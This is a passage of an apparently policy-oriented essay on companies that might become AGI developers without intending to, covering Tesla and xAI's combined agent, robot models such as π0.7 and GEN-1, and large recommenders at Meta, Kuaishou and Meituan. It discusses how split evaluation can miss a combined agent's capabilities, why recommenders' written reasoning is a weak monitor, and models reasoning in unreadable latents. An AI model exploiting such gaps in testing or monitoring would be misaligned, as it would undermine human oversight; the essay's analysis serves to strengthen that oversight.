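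Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published comparisons of its cars with human drivers. In one, covering 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel, Kusano and colleagues (2025) found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo goes beyond counting crashes by also using a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) divides the hazards into those from the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road and its day-to-day operation. Engineers have to show that the remaining risk from each is reasonable before the cars carry passengers.

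A safety case works well for driving because engineers can state where, when and in what weather the car will operate, then list most of what might go wrong. A safety case for an agent that can open any program is much harder to write, and evidence that the car avoids pedestrians wouldn't help. A company could have an excellent driving safety record and still not know whether its models could help someone break into a power station's computers. That record might even make the directors too confident that the safety team has AI risk covered.

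### Waymo went the other way

Waymo has also combined a fast driving network with a language model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A second part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes that require more understanding, such as a burning vehicle in the road ahead. Both feed a component that predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. Waymo then trains smaller models, which can run in the car, to imitate the large ones.

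An earlier Waymo research model, EMMA (2024), was built directly on Gemini and wrote its planned route as a list of coordinates in text. Because EMMA writes text, it could meet the European shortcut for classifying models as general-purpose, and Waymo would then have to check how much of Gemini's general ability remained after the training on driving.

The two companies' designs look alike, but Waymo uses a general model to choose a path for a car, while Tesla gives a fast controller a mouse and keyboard, and with them access to almost anything a person can do on a computer. The risk that Waymo's Gemini-based component will do something unrelated to driving is small as long as its output goes only to the car, but Tesla's agent has no such limit unless somebody builds one.

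The question of who should test for dangerous capabilities is also simpler for Waymo. Google DeepMind makes Gemini and has a framework for testing it, and Alphabet owns both Google DeepMind and Waymo. That doesn't guarantee that anyone tests Waymo's version of Gemini, but Alphabet could order the tests.

### Who tests an agent made by two companies

SpaceX and Tesla share a chief executive, but they are separate companies with different shareholders. Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI in January 2026, and the investment became a small indirect stake in SpaceX when SpaceX bought xAI in February. Digital Optimus is part of the investment agreement. Each company could test its own half of Digital Optimus carefully and still miss what the two halves can do together.

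Suppose a harmful task requires an agent to make a good plan and then carry it out in a program that has only a graphical interface. Grok produces a workable plan 80% of the time but can operate the program from ordinary screenshots only 10% of the time. If the two steps are independent, SpaceX measures a success rate of 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% and concludes that the risk is low. Tesla's network can operate the program 90% of the time but can't make the plan, so Tesla measures a success rate near zero. Together, the two systems succeed 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. These figures are invented, and many real cyberattacks use a command line, where faster mouse control would add little. The calculation still shows why somebody has to test the combined agent.

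Grok's developer, xAI, is the more obvious candidate. It has published a safety framework, which a later section examines, while Tesla does not appear to have one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such policies at twelve companies, including xAI but not Tesla. Tesla may test its agent privately, but it has publicly promised to watch for crashes, not for dangerous capabilities. If Tesla's engineers improve the fast network in a software update, SpaceX may see no reason to test Grok again, because Grok hasn't changed.

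The law doesn't clearly assign responsibility for testing either. Grok is a general-purpose model under the European rules, and its provider has to consider how others will use it. Tesla's half is harder to classify. A network that presses keys can type a sentence one letter at a time, so it arguably generates text, but the words may all come from Grok. California's rule on affiliates could add Tesla's revenue to SpaceX's if Musk controls both companies, but it wouldn't make Tesla responsible for testing.

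Two of Tesla's plans would make the question more urgent. Its next chip, AI5, should enter mass production in the second quarter of 2027 with about ten times the computing power of AI4, according to 刘, so Tesla could put a much larger network in the fast half. And if a tenth of Tesla's 1.7 million paying FSD customers let their parked cars do office work, Tesla would be running 170,000 agents on hardware it doesn't own. SpaceX could stop most of them from doing anything complicated by cutting off Grok, but this safeguard gets weaker as the car's own computer becomes able to do more of the planning.

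A merger between Tesla and SpaceX could settle who is responsible. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told shareholders on 3 December that talks were progressing but that the companies had not reached a deal and might never do so. Holders of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares would have to approve any deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Until a merger happens, the two companies could specify in their agreement which of them tests the finished agent and how large a change to either half requires a new test.

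## Robot-model companies: Physical Intelligence and its competitors

Tesla trains the software for its own humanoid robot, Optimus. Several younger companies train models meant to control many kinds of robot, including machines that other firms build. Physical Intelligence wants to create "a model that will control any robot to do any task". Its competitors include Generalist, Skild AI and Figure, which also makes humanoid robots. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

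These companies talk openly about generality, but they mostly mean generality of movement. What they build their models from largely determines whether the models also contain knowledge unrelated to movement.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the current boom to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google made RT-2 by taking a language model that could also process images and training it to output robot actions directly.

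Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a recent example. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how the company built it. They started from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters that can already read text and interpret pictures. They then trained it on recordings of robots at work, many of them with a person operating the robot. Each recording pairs what the cameras saw and how the joints were positioned with the movements that followed, and staff add a written description of the task. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of:

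log p(next movements | recent images and joint positions, prompt)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded movements, so this is the same imitation training that works for driving networks, with a written prompt as the goal.

Physical Intelligence adds a smaller network to its main model because a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, while a robot joint can move to any angle. This network, called the action expert, has 860 million parameters and takes the main model's internal activity as input. In five steps, it refines random noise into a smooth sequence of 50 commands, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new sequence.

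The prompt can also state how fast and how well the robot should work. This lets the company train on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, because it can label a poor recording 2 out of 5 and later ask the robot for a 5. In a laundry experiment, a model trained with these labels kept improving as the company added worse recordings. Without the labels, the extra recordings could make the model worse.

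### What the model inherits

The base model supplies knowledge that would be very expensive to collect with robots. If someone asks π0.7 to pick up the object they would use to eat soup, the task requires knowledge of what a spoon is for. Training on robot data could overwrite this knowledge, so Physical Intelligence also keeps training the model on ordinary text, questions about pictures and video captions. It also stops the action expert's training from changing the main model, which instead learns a simpler version of the movements, represented as tokens.

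So the company deliberately preserves some of Gemma's general ability, but its experiments measure only how this affects robot performance. They don't show how capable Gemma was in chemistry or programming, or how much of that ability remains, although the EU's exemption for narrow models depends on such abilities.

Physical Intelligence also adapted a second general model, a 14-billion-parameter image generator trained on web data, to draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later. In one test, staff asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data showed only moves from fridge to microwave. The robot succeeded only when it had the generated pictures.

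### From π0 to π0.7

| Model | Released | Main advance |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | One model for many tasks and several kinds of robot |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | Cleaning kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen |
| π*0.6 | November 2025 | Reinforcement learning on real tasks, such as making espresso and folding boxes |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | Combining familiar skills to do new tasks |

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed far more of them than π0.5 or π0.6 did. Across the company's experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot.

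Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on small, light arms and none on a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms. π0.7 still folded T-shirts with the industrial arms 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. People using the small robot had usually tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, but π0.7 gripped it vertically on the large one, which suited the longer arms better. The model also scooped rice into a cooker and pressed down the plunger of a French press, although nobody had collected robot data for either task.

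This kind of transfer improved quickly between versions. When the company moved two packing tasks from the large arms to small ones, π0.5 did very badly and π0.6 did well. When it moved another task from a small two-armed robot to a large one-armed robot, only π0.7 did well.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether a task is really new to the model, because their dataset is so large that a related skill may appear in it under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They also found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This suggests that new skills come from the variety of the data as a whole, and that engineers have to test the model to find these skills because they can't reliably predict them from the list of recorded tasks.

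In *Where Autonomy Works*, an outside review that predates π0.7, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that companies rarely show whether a skill transfers to new objects or places. They credit Physical Intelligence with showing this for laundry and tidying. But its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks that included unlocking a door, even after training for each task. The robot unlocking the door lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Skild showed a robot putting earphones into their case, but didn't show it handling any other object. Figure's robot sorted packages for an hour with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a person's speed.

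### Generalist's scaling law

Generalist relies less on other companies' models. It collects data from people who wear low-cost recording devices while they work, and had about 270,000 hours of it by November 2025. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while models with 7 billion kept improving. For a large enough model, this formula predicts the error on a given task:

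L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

L is the model's error in predicting the next movement after training on the task, D is the amount of general data used to train it beforehand, and D꜀ and α are constants that Generalist fits to its results. If α were 0.1, an invented value, ten times as much general data would reduce the error by about 21%.

In April 2026 the company released GEN-1, which it had trained from scratch on more than half a million hours of physical data. Generalist gives these success rates:

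| Task | No general pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. But it had trained on these tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with π0.7's 60–80% on new ones.

Generalist also reports behaviour it did not train for. When a washer slipped in the robot's grip, GEN-1 sometimes put it down and picked it up again, pushed it partly into a slot to get a better hold, or used the other hand. The scaling law would not have predicted these behaviours, because it forecasts only the size of an error. A company could therefore forecast its next model's success rate accurately without anticipating how the model would succeed.

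### The compute gap

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models for handling objects used about 1% as much training compute as frontier models in other fields. That is still the best public estimate. Physical Intelligence was much further behind:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Google DeepMind | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| π0 | Physical Intelligence | October 2024 | 6.1 × 10²² |
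| Helix | Figure | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Nvidia | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Grok 4 (language model) | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Training Grok 4 took about 8,000 times as much compute as training π0.5. The figures for robot models include the training of the base model, which usually accounts for most of the total. The most compute Epoch found anyone using for robot training itself was about 10²³ FLOP.

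The gap in training compute did not appear to be closing. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows about 4.5-fold a year for robot models and about fivefold for frontier language models. Individual robot models show even less sign of catching up, since GR00T-N1.5 used hardly more compute than RT-2 had two years earlier. Some of the strongest robot models come from companies that could easily afford larger runs, so Epoch attributes the gap to a shortage of robot data and possibly to hardware limits.

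The shortage of data has since eased. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of first-person video. Robot models are growing too. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a model ten times the size of π0.7. If all its parameters are active, training it on about 33 trillion tokens would reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, whereas π0.7 would need about 330 trillion. Language models have also kept growing, so none of this shows that the gap has narrowed.

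But a robot company can close the gap at once by using a bigger base model. Google did this in 2022 with PaLM-SayCan, which used the language model PaLM to choose a robot's next step. Epoch counts PaLM-SayCan's compute as 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as for PaLM, which was then at the frontier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a later family of robot models built on Gemini 2.0. Epoch left those models out because it couldn't estimate their compute, so its 1% figure may not apply to Google.

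Most start-ups have had little reason to copy Google. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) points out that small models are already good enough to interpret a robot's instructions. Large models also respond more slowly, and a robot can't wait long in the middle of a movement.

### What the companies test

Physical Intelligence measures how often its robots finish a task, how far they get through it and how many tasks they complete in an hour. Generalist measures reliability and speed, and describes how its robots improvise. Outside reviewers also mainly ask whether robots work. Rivière and Denain judge them by reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

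In one test, Physical Intelligence staff told a robot to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what it had learned. The robot followed the instruction much more often with π0.7 than with earlier models, and Ai and colleagues reasonably count this as progress. But a robot that follows unusual instructions more faithfully will also follow harmful ones more faithfully, unless something else stops it. None of the paper's main experiments tests whether the robot refuses instructions it should not carry out.

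Google DeepMind has developed a test of semantic safety called ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used images of real scenes and hospital injury reports to produce 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, as described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They also worked on "constitutions", written rules for a robot's model to follow. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes the second version of the test, which covers common-sense facts about physical safety, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child hot coffee. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes combining such judgement with physical and operational safeguards, on the principle that each layer will miss some accidents that another can catch.

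Google DeepMind, which created ASIMOV, is the only one of these companies that clearly uses it. Neither the main experiments on π0.7 nor Generalist's announcement of GEN-1 includes an ASIMOV score. Generalist does note that improvised physical actions have real consequences and can be a liability. It says it aims to get better at steering its models towards what users want, but gives no test of how well it can do so now.

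ASIMOV would not detect most frontier risks, because it is mainly about accidents. Someone could use a laboratory robot to make a toxin by giving it one instruction at a time, such as to measure a liquid, heat a flask or filter the result. Each step may look safe even though the whole plan is dangerous, and the plan could come from a different model or from a person. A company would have to examine the complete sequence to notice the danger.

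Physical Intelligence has a good opportunity to check for worrying uses of its models, because the training and most of the control run through its online service. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes this service, which began in October 2026. Customers upload recordings, the company trains a model on them, and the robot usually receives its commands over the internet. One customer's machine loads dump trucks in Utah with nobody inside it. Another customer, Almond, wants its robot to build copies of itself, and has trained it to smooth parts used in its own assembly. Physical Intelligence can't check how people use π0 after downloading it. It released that model's weights in February 2025.

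### Are these companies AGI developers?

Some robot-model companies say they are developing AGI, at least for the physical world. Generalist says it has been committed to "physical AGI" since its first day. It argues that a machine needs experience of the physical world to make sense of what people have written about it. Much human work is also physical, so an AI that could only write would fall far short of doing everything people do. On this view, Generalist's aim makes it an AGI developer, and Physical Intelligence's goal of having any robot do any task is nearly as ambitious.

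But if AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work, a robot that does laundry perfectly is not much closer to it. The frontier risks described earlier also depend mainly on knowledge, planning and access to computers. π0.7 is weak at planning. When staff asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it needed a person to talk it through the steps. Errors also add up over a long task. If a robot succeeds at each step 80% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes a ten-step task only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. For now, these companies' own models do not seem to raise frontier risks.

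A robot model that could plan a long, unfamiliar task without a person or a separate language model would change this judgement, and π0.7 is closer to that than it first appears. After coaching the robot, Ai and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of π0.7 on the coach's instructions. The second copy then instructed the first, and the pair did about as well as the robot had with a human coach. This has been shown only for tasks that somebody had already coached. Physical Intelligence could test whether the pair can plan unfamiliar tasks by giving it a goal that takes dozens of steps and that nobody has coached, in a building new to both copies. If the pair succeeded regularly, the company would have good reason to test what else the model could plan.

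General-purpose models may master robot control before specialized robot models do. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI broke up the team and moved its researchers to other teams because GPT-6 Astra and the company's other general models could control robots directly. At the start of the year, the researchers had expected to build on video models such as Sora. Anthropic found that a chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, write its own tools and slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. The chat model could not control a humanoid robot without help from a model trained for that purpose.

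In the Substack version of the FAI essay, ameliakmichael argues that if this continues, frontier models could bypass the robot companies' way of scaling altogether. A robot company that fell behind would then have a strong commercial reason to replace its small base model with a frontier model. Its engineers might see this as a routine product upgrade, although the new model could know far more about chemistry and hacking than the old one. Physical Intelligence could prepare now by committing to test for dangerous capabilities whenever it changes its base model.

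## Recommender companies: Meta, Kuaishou and Meituan

The teams that choose the next video or advertisement on a large platform train some of the biggest models in the world, but unlike robot-model companies, they mostly talk about clicks and watch time rather than generality. A company like this could become an AGI developer if its recommender became general, or if its business supplied the chips, money and engineers for a separate general model. The second has already happened at Meta and, on a smaller scale, at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. The first has not, but it is less far-fetched now that platforms have begun to build recommenders out of language models.

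### From hand-built features to one timeline

For about a decade, platforms built recommenders from features, which are numbers and categories that engineers design by hand. One such feature, how often someone has clicked on travel videos, helps predict whether they will click on another. A large system has thousands of features, and extra computing power soon stops improving it. At Meta, quality levelled off at about 200 billion parameters.

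Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, replaced Meta's features with a single timeline of what each user saw and did:

item 1, action 1, item 2, action 2, item 3, …

The model learns to continue this timeline, much as a language model learns to continue a sentence. It predicts what the user will do with a given item, so the platform can rank candidates. It can also predict the next item the user will engage with, which helps the platform find those candidates among billions of items. Facts that rarely change, such as the user's city, go into the timeline only when they change. Zhai and colleagues dropped counts and averages, because a model that reads the whole history can infer them.

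They also changed attention, the step in which a transformer decides how much weight to give each earlier entry. Ordinary attention turns the weights into shares that add up to 1. Someone with 2 cooking videos among the 4 they watched then looks much like someone with 200 among 400, although the second person has shown far more interest in cooking. The new design, called HSTU, skips this step, so the number of relevant past actions still affects the result. On artificial data, this change alone raised how often the right item appeared in the model's top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

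The largest models had 1.5 trillion parameters. In live tests, the new ranking model improved Meta's main measure of engagement by 12.4%. Zhai and colleagues also found a scaling law for ranking:

E = 0.549 − 0.0053 × ln C

E is a measure of prediction error, and C is the training compute used per day, in units of 10¹⁵ operations. Using ten times as much compute reduces the error by 0.0053 × 2.3 ≈ 0.012. Meta considers a reduction of even 0.001 significant, because it usually improves the main product metrics by about 0.5%. A platform that earns billions from advertising therefore has a commercial reason to keep scaling.

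At the top of the range, a year's training used about as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the usual formula for training compute gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but only about a thirtieth of its threshold for systemic risk.

The model is less formidable than its 1.5 trillion parameters suggest, because most of a large recommender's parameters usually sit in lookup tables. These hold a row of numbers for each item or user, and the model reads only a few rows at a time. Data, however, is abundant. In slides from July 2024, Zhai and colleagues estimated that recommendation systems generate 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens of activity every day. Meta trained Llama 3, its language model of that year, on about 15 trillion tokens in total. A large platform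 will probably run out of chips before it runs out of data, unlike robot companies, which have been short of data.

### GEM and OneRec

Meta trains its advertising model, GEM (Generative Ads Recommendation Model), on ads and on how people respond to ads and ordinary posts. It then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models, which choose the ads people see. Meta (2025) called GEM the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation and credited it with 5% more ad conversions (purchases and other results advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025.

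By August 2026 GEM had trillions of parameters in lookup tables and billions elsewhere, according to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). It trained on several thousand of the latest GPUs, and its training compute had quadrupled in a year. Meta gives no total, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose it uses 5,000 processors, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 20% of their peak speed, which is the bottom of the range Meta reports:

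5,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

At that rate, GEM would use 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 58 days. GEM may well have passed that threshold, since Meta keeps training it on new data. Meta would still not have to notify the EU, because GEM only makes predictions about ads.

Meta does not expect to stop scaling either. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the part of GEM that processes a user's history, and reports that this part's scaling law shows "no signs of saturation". The part learns more from a mixture of views, clicks and purchases than from a long list of one kind of action.

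Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with about 400 million daily users, publishes more of its figures. Most platforms pass candidates through a series of models that each shorten the list. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces them with a single model that outputs its recommendation as a code. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes each video's code as three numbers that run from coarse to fine, like a country, a city and a street. Each number has 8,192 possible values, which allows about 550 billion codes. Similar videos share the first part of their codes, so the model can handle a new video sensibly before anyone has watched it.

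| Kuaishou's model | Date | Size | Change in time spent in the main app and its Lite version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec | June 2025 | Up to 2.6 billion parameters | +0.54% and +1.24% over the older system |
| OneRec-V2 | August 2025 | Up to 8 billion, with 1 billion in use | +0.47% and +0.74% over OneRec |

OneRec handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's recommendation requests, and cost about a tenth as much to run as the older system. The usual compute formula works badly for it. A version with 0.9 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to at most 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. But those tokens are only the codes that the model writes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) puts the share of computation spent on reading users' histories at almost 98%, so the true total could be about 7 × 10²². (The second version cut total computation by 94%, mainly by reading histories more cheaply.)

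A recommender also never finishes training, because tastes change and people constantly upload new videos. Kuaishou's system processed 18 billion examples a day, and its initial training used 100 billion. A year at that rate would use about 66 times as much compute as the initial training, or up to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even a fairly small recommender could therefore gradually reach a legal compute threshold without anyone having to approve a large training run.

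### Could a model that learns from clicks become general?

A recommender would probably not become AGI just by getting larger. It can learn, without learning any chemistry, that people who watch chemistry videos tend to watch more of them. Zhai and colleagues' results fit this. A model given only the content of items had the right item among its top 100 just 11.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the full model, so people's past actions were much more informative than the items' content. A recommender also cannot answer a question or write a program, because it can only output items and predicted actions.

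Even a trillion clicks would contain very little about how to break into a computer, because a click is only the result of someone's reasoning. Predicting the next word also sounded like a narrow task once, and it produced models that can write software, but those models learned from text in which people had written down their reasoning and knowledge. Perhaps predicting what billions of people will do next requires an equally rich understanding, but it would be an understanding of their moods, plans and beliefs.

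A recommender can do harm without being general. Nvidia's policy lists manipulation among its frontier hazards, and a model that predicts what will hold each person's attention could obviously be used to manipulate people. Facebook's part in the violence in Myanmar (covered in a later section) involved nothing close to AGI. A company that tested all its models for knowledge of weapons could still miss this kind of harm.

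Meta also plans to extend GEM beyond clicks. In 2025 it said GEM would learn from text, images, audio and video, use more computation for reasoning, and support agents that automate work for advertisers. A model that did all of this would need a new assessment.

### Recommenders that can read and write

In their 2024 slides, Zhai and colleagues doubted that the next recommenders should be built on language models. They thought general knowledge helped mainly with new items that nobody had clicked on yet. On a public dataset of film ratings, a language model with no special training scored 6.9 for ranking quality, while the best recommender scored 18.9.

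Google had found a way round the problem by October 2025. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes how Google added codes for YouTube videos to a language model's vocabulary, as if they were new words. Google then trained the model on roughly 260 billion more tokens. Half the examples were viewing histories, and the other half linked each video's code to its title, description and speech, so that the model could connect the codes with what it had already learned. Finally, Google fine-tuned the model to predict the next video a user would click on. The largest version used about 900 million active parameters. YouTube now uses PLUM to find candidate videos, both long and short, to recommend.

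After the second stage, the model could still write ordinary text and learn a new task from a few examples. He and colleagues used standard text benchmarks to track how much general language ability it lost. So the model was not limited to a narrow task the way a click model is, at least until the final fine-tuning.

Kuaishou then made its recommender reason in words before choosing a video. The first such model, *OneRec-Think* (2025), increased time spent in the app by 0.15%. The reasoning itself may have contributed little. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), also from Kuaishou, acknowledges that neither OneRec-Think nor a later model did significantly better on recommendation benchmarks when it reasoned first. The report's explanation is that the models hadn't learned what the video codes stood for, and that their training examples of reasoning were poorly structured.

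The team therefore taught its new model, OneReason, first to describe an item from its code, then to relate items to one another, then to trace how a user's interest had developed, and only then to recommend something. When the team applied reinforcement learning to all of Kuaishou's businesses at once, the reasoning version still did worse than the version without reasoning. The team then trained a specialist model for each business and merged them, much as Nvidia did with its teacher models. With both changes, the model got better results when it reasoned than when it didn't.

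Kuaishou also checked how much general ability survives specialised training, which Physical Intelligence's experiments on π0.7 did not. It reports that the 8-billion-parameter OneReason keeps the general capabilities of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. Kuaishou would find it hard to argue to a European regulator that such a model is narrow. But the team called this test a "sanity check" and ran it to make sure that training on videos hadn't damaged the model, so a high score was good news. The same benchmark could have served as a warning if someone had decided beforehand what score would trigger further tests.

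*Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that reading a recommender's reasoning is a good way to monitor it. In its case study, OneRec-Think made vague or unsupported statements, misidentified videos the user had watched, and treated the video it was supposed to predict as one the user had already seen. Accurate reasoning didn't always improve its predictions.

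Kuaishou's newest model, described in *OneLatent* (2026), learns from written reasoning but in everyday use works through a compact internal representation that people can't read. It handles more than ten times as many requests as a version that writes its reasoning out, and it recommends more accurately. Kuaishou estimates that it raised advertising revenue in local services by 9.6%, so the company has strong commercial reasons to prefer it. The model kept its general abilities through this training too.

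None of these models is anywhere near the frontier. Kuaishou has to answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each within half a second, so running a huge model for every one is impractical. This limits the first route, though less so at Meta. GEM works mostly as a teacher for other models, so Meta can make it much larger than any model that has to respond to a user. Meta is also scaling up the models that do respond (Meta, 2026). One of them has about a trillion parameters and answers in under a second, according to Sekar and Lyons in *Meta VP Matt Steiner on Ads Infra, GPUs, MTIA, and LLM-Written Kernels*.

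### Chips for Reels

Meta's general models owe a good deal to its short videos. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he had bought so many GPUs before the boom in language models because he wanted them for Reels, Meta's answer to TikTok. Instagram and Facebook had mostly chosen among thousands of posts from people and pages a user followed, but recommending videos from strangers meant choosing among hundreds of millions.

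Meta didn't have enough chips to catch up with TikTok as fast as Zuckerberg wanted. He decided never to be in that position again, so he ordered enough GPUs for Reels and the feeds and then doubled the order. He expected to use the spare ones to train some kind of large model, probably for recommending content. They turned out to be very useful for language models, but he admitted that the decision "came from being behind".

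In his account, Meta came to pursue AGI just as gradually. After ChatGPT appeared, Meta set up a group to build models for its own products, such as assistants and customer service for businesses. At first it wasn't clear to him that these products needed full AGI. Meta gave coding a low priority in Llama 2 because few people would ask WhatsApp for help with a program. Then it found that training on code made models more rigorous on other subjects. Customer service also turned out to require multi-step reasoning, because customers often don't know exactly what they want. He concluded that "we've got to solve general intelligence."

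This resembles the gradual scaling-up in the opening section, though Zuckerberg was telling the story afterwards. The important difference is that Meta had run an AI research laboratory for about ten years, and by his account its researchers already saw their work as leading towards general intelligence. Meta had the idea of general intelligence before it had the chips, much as Liang did at High-Flyer.

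By then Meta was training at the frontier. It expected to have 350,000 GPUs by the end of 2024, many of them still used for Reels and the feeds, and had built two clusters of more than 20,000 GPUs each for its largest models. Training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 405-billion-parameter version would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same amount of data, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

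### Meituan's LongCat

Meituan is best known for delivering meals. In September 2025 it published *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), which describes a large general-purpose language model. Some parts of the model do no computation and simply pass a token along, so easy tokens cost less than hard ones and the number of active parameters varies. Meituan puts the average at about 27 billion and the training data at more than 20 trillion tokens:

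6 × (2.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about half the training compute Nvidia used for Nemotron 3 Ultra and a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is also 32 times the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, and this model is clearly general-purpose.

Meituan's choice of tests suggests why it wanted such a model. It built a benchmark, VitaBench, from real business situations, and reports that LongCat-Flash did better on it than other language models. An agent that can handle a complicated order or booking would be worth a lot to Meituan whether or not anyone there cares about AGI. Meituan also created Meeseeks, a benchmark that tests whether a model can follow instructions over several rounds of feedback. LongCat-Flash scored about as well as frontier models on it.

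*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) continued the LongCat series in January 2026, so the series was not a one-off experiment. Meituan certainly knew that it was training a general model, as Nvidia did, but that does not show whether it considered the risks.

### What the companies measure

Recommendation teams constantly measure what users do, and they notice some unwanted effects quickly. Kuaishou tracks how long people stay, whether they come back, and how often they like, follow or comment. When it trained its recommender OneRec to maximise only the predicted chance that someone would watch a video, people spent longer in the app but watched fewer videos. In one test, the drop in videos watched grew from 4% to 10%. Kuaishou switched to a broader score, which increased both time in the app and the number of videos watched.

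These measures of engagement don't show whether people are better off. Zhai and colleagues hoped that a model which reads a user's whole history would favour long-term benefit over clickbait and fake news, but their experiments measured only engagement and consumption. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess whether their services, including their recommenders, spread illegal content or damage users' wellbeing. Like Tesla's road-safety record, neither the engagement measures nor these assessments show whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

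Of the three companies, Meta has done the most to find out whether it has become an AGI developer. METR's 2025 survey covers twelve safety policies, including Meta's, and Meta tested whether Llama 3 could help people plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks. The survey includes neither Kuaishou nor Meituan, but a company can run such tests without publishing a policy.

SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* describes how Meta moved in 2025 from gradually improving its products with AI to openly pursuing superintelligence, with spending on chips and staff to match. Meta's advertising engineers, by contrast, describe their work in terms of conversions, response times and how busy the GPUs are. They may be right that GEM needs no more than that. But they also write fast kernels for training very large models and expect agents to take over part of this work, so the advertising department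 is helping to automate AI development.

The people at Meta who know how to test for dangerous capabilities may never hear about a change to an advertising model. Meta could require its recommendation teams to tell them whenever a recommender starts from a language model, gains the ability to write free text or begins to use tools.

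## Collaborations Pharmaceuticals: a drug-discovery firm that was asked about weapons

Unlike at Meta, nobody at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had thought that tests for dangerous capabilities might concern them. The small private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, and uses AI to predict which molecules will be toxic so that it can avoid them. Its software is narrow, and nobody would call the company an AGI developer. But it encountered one of the frontier risks, chemical weapons, and its staff wrote a candid account of why they had not anticipated it.

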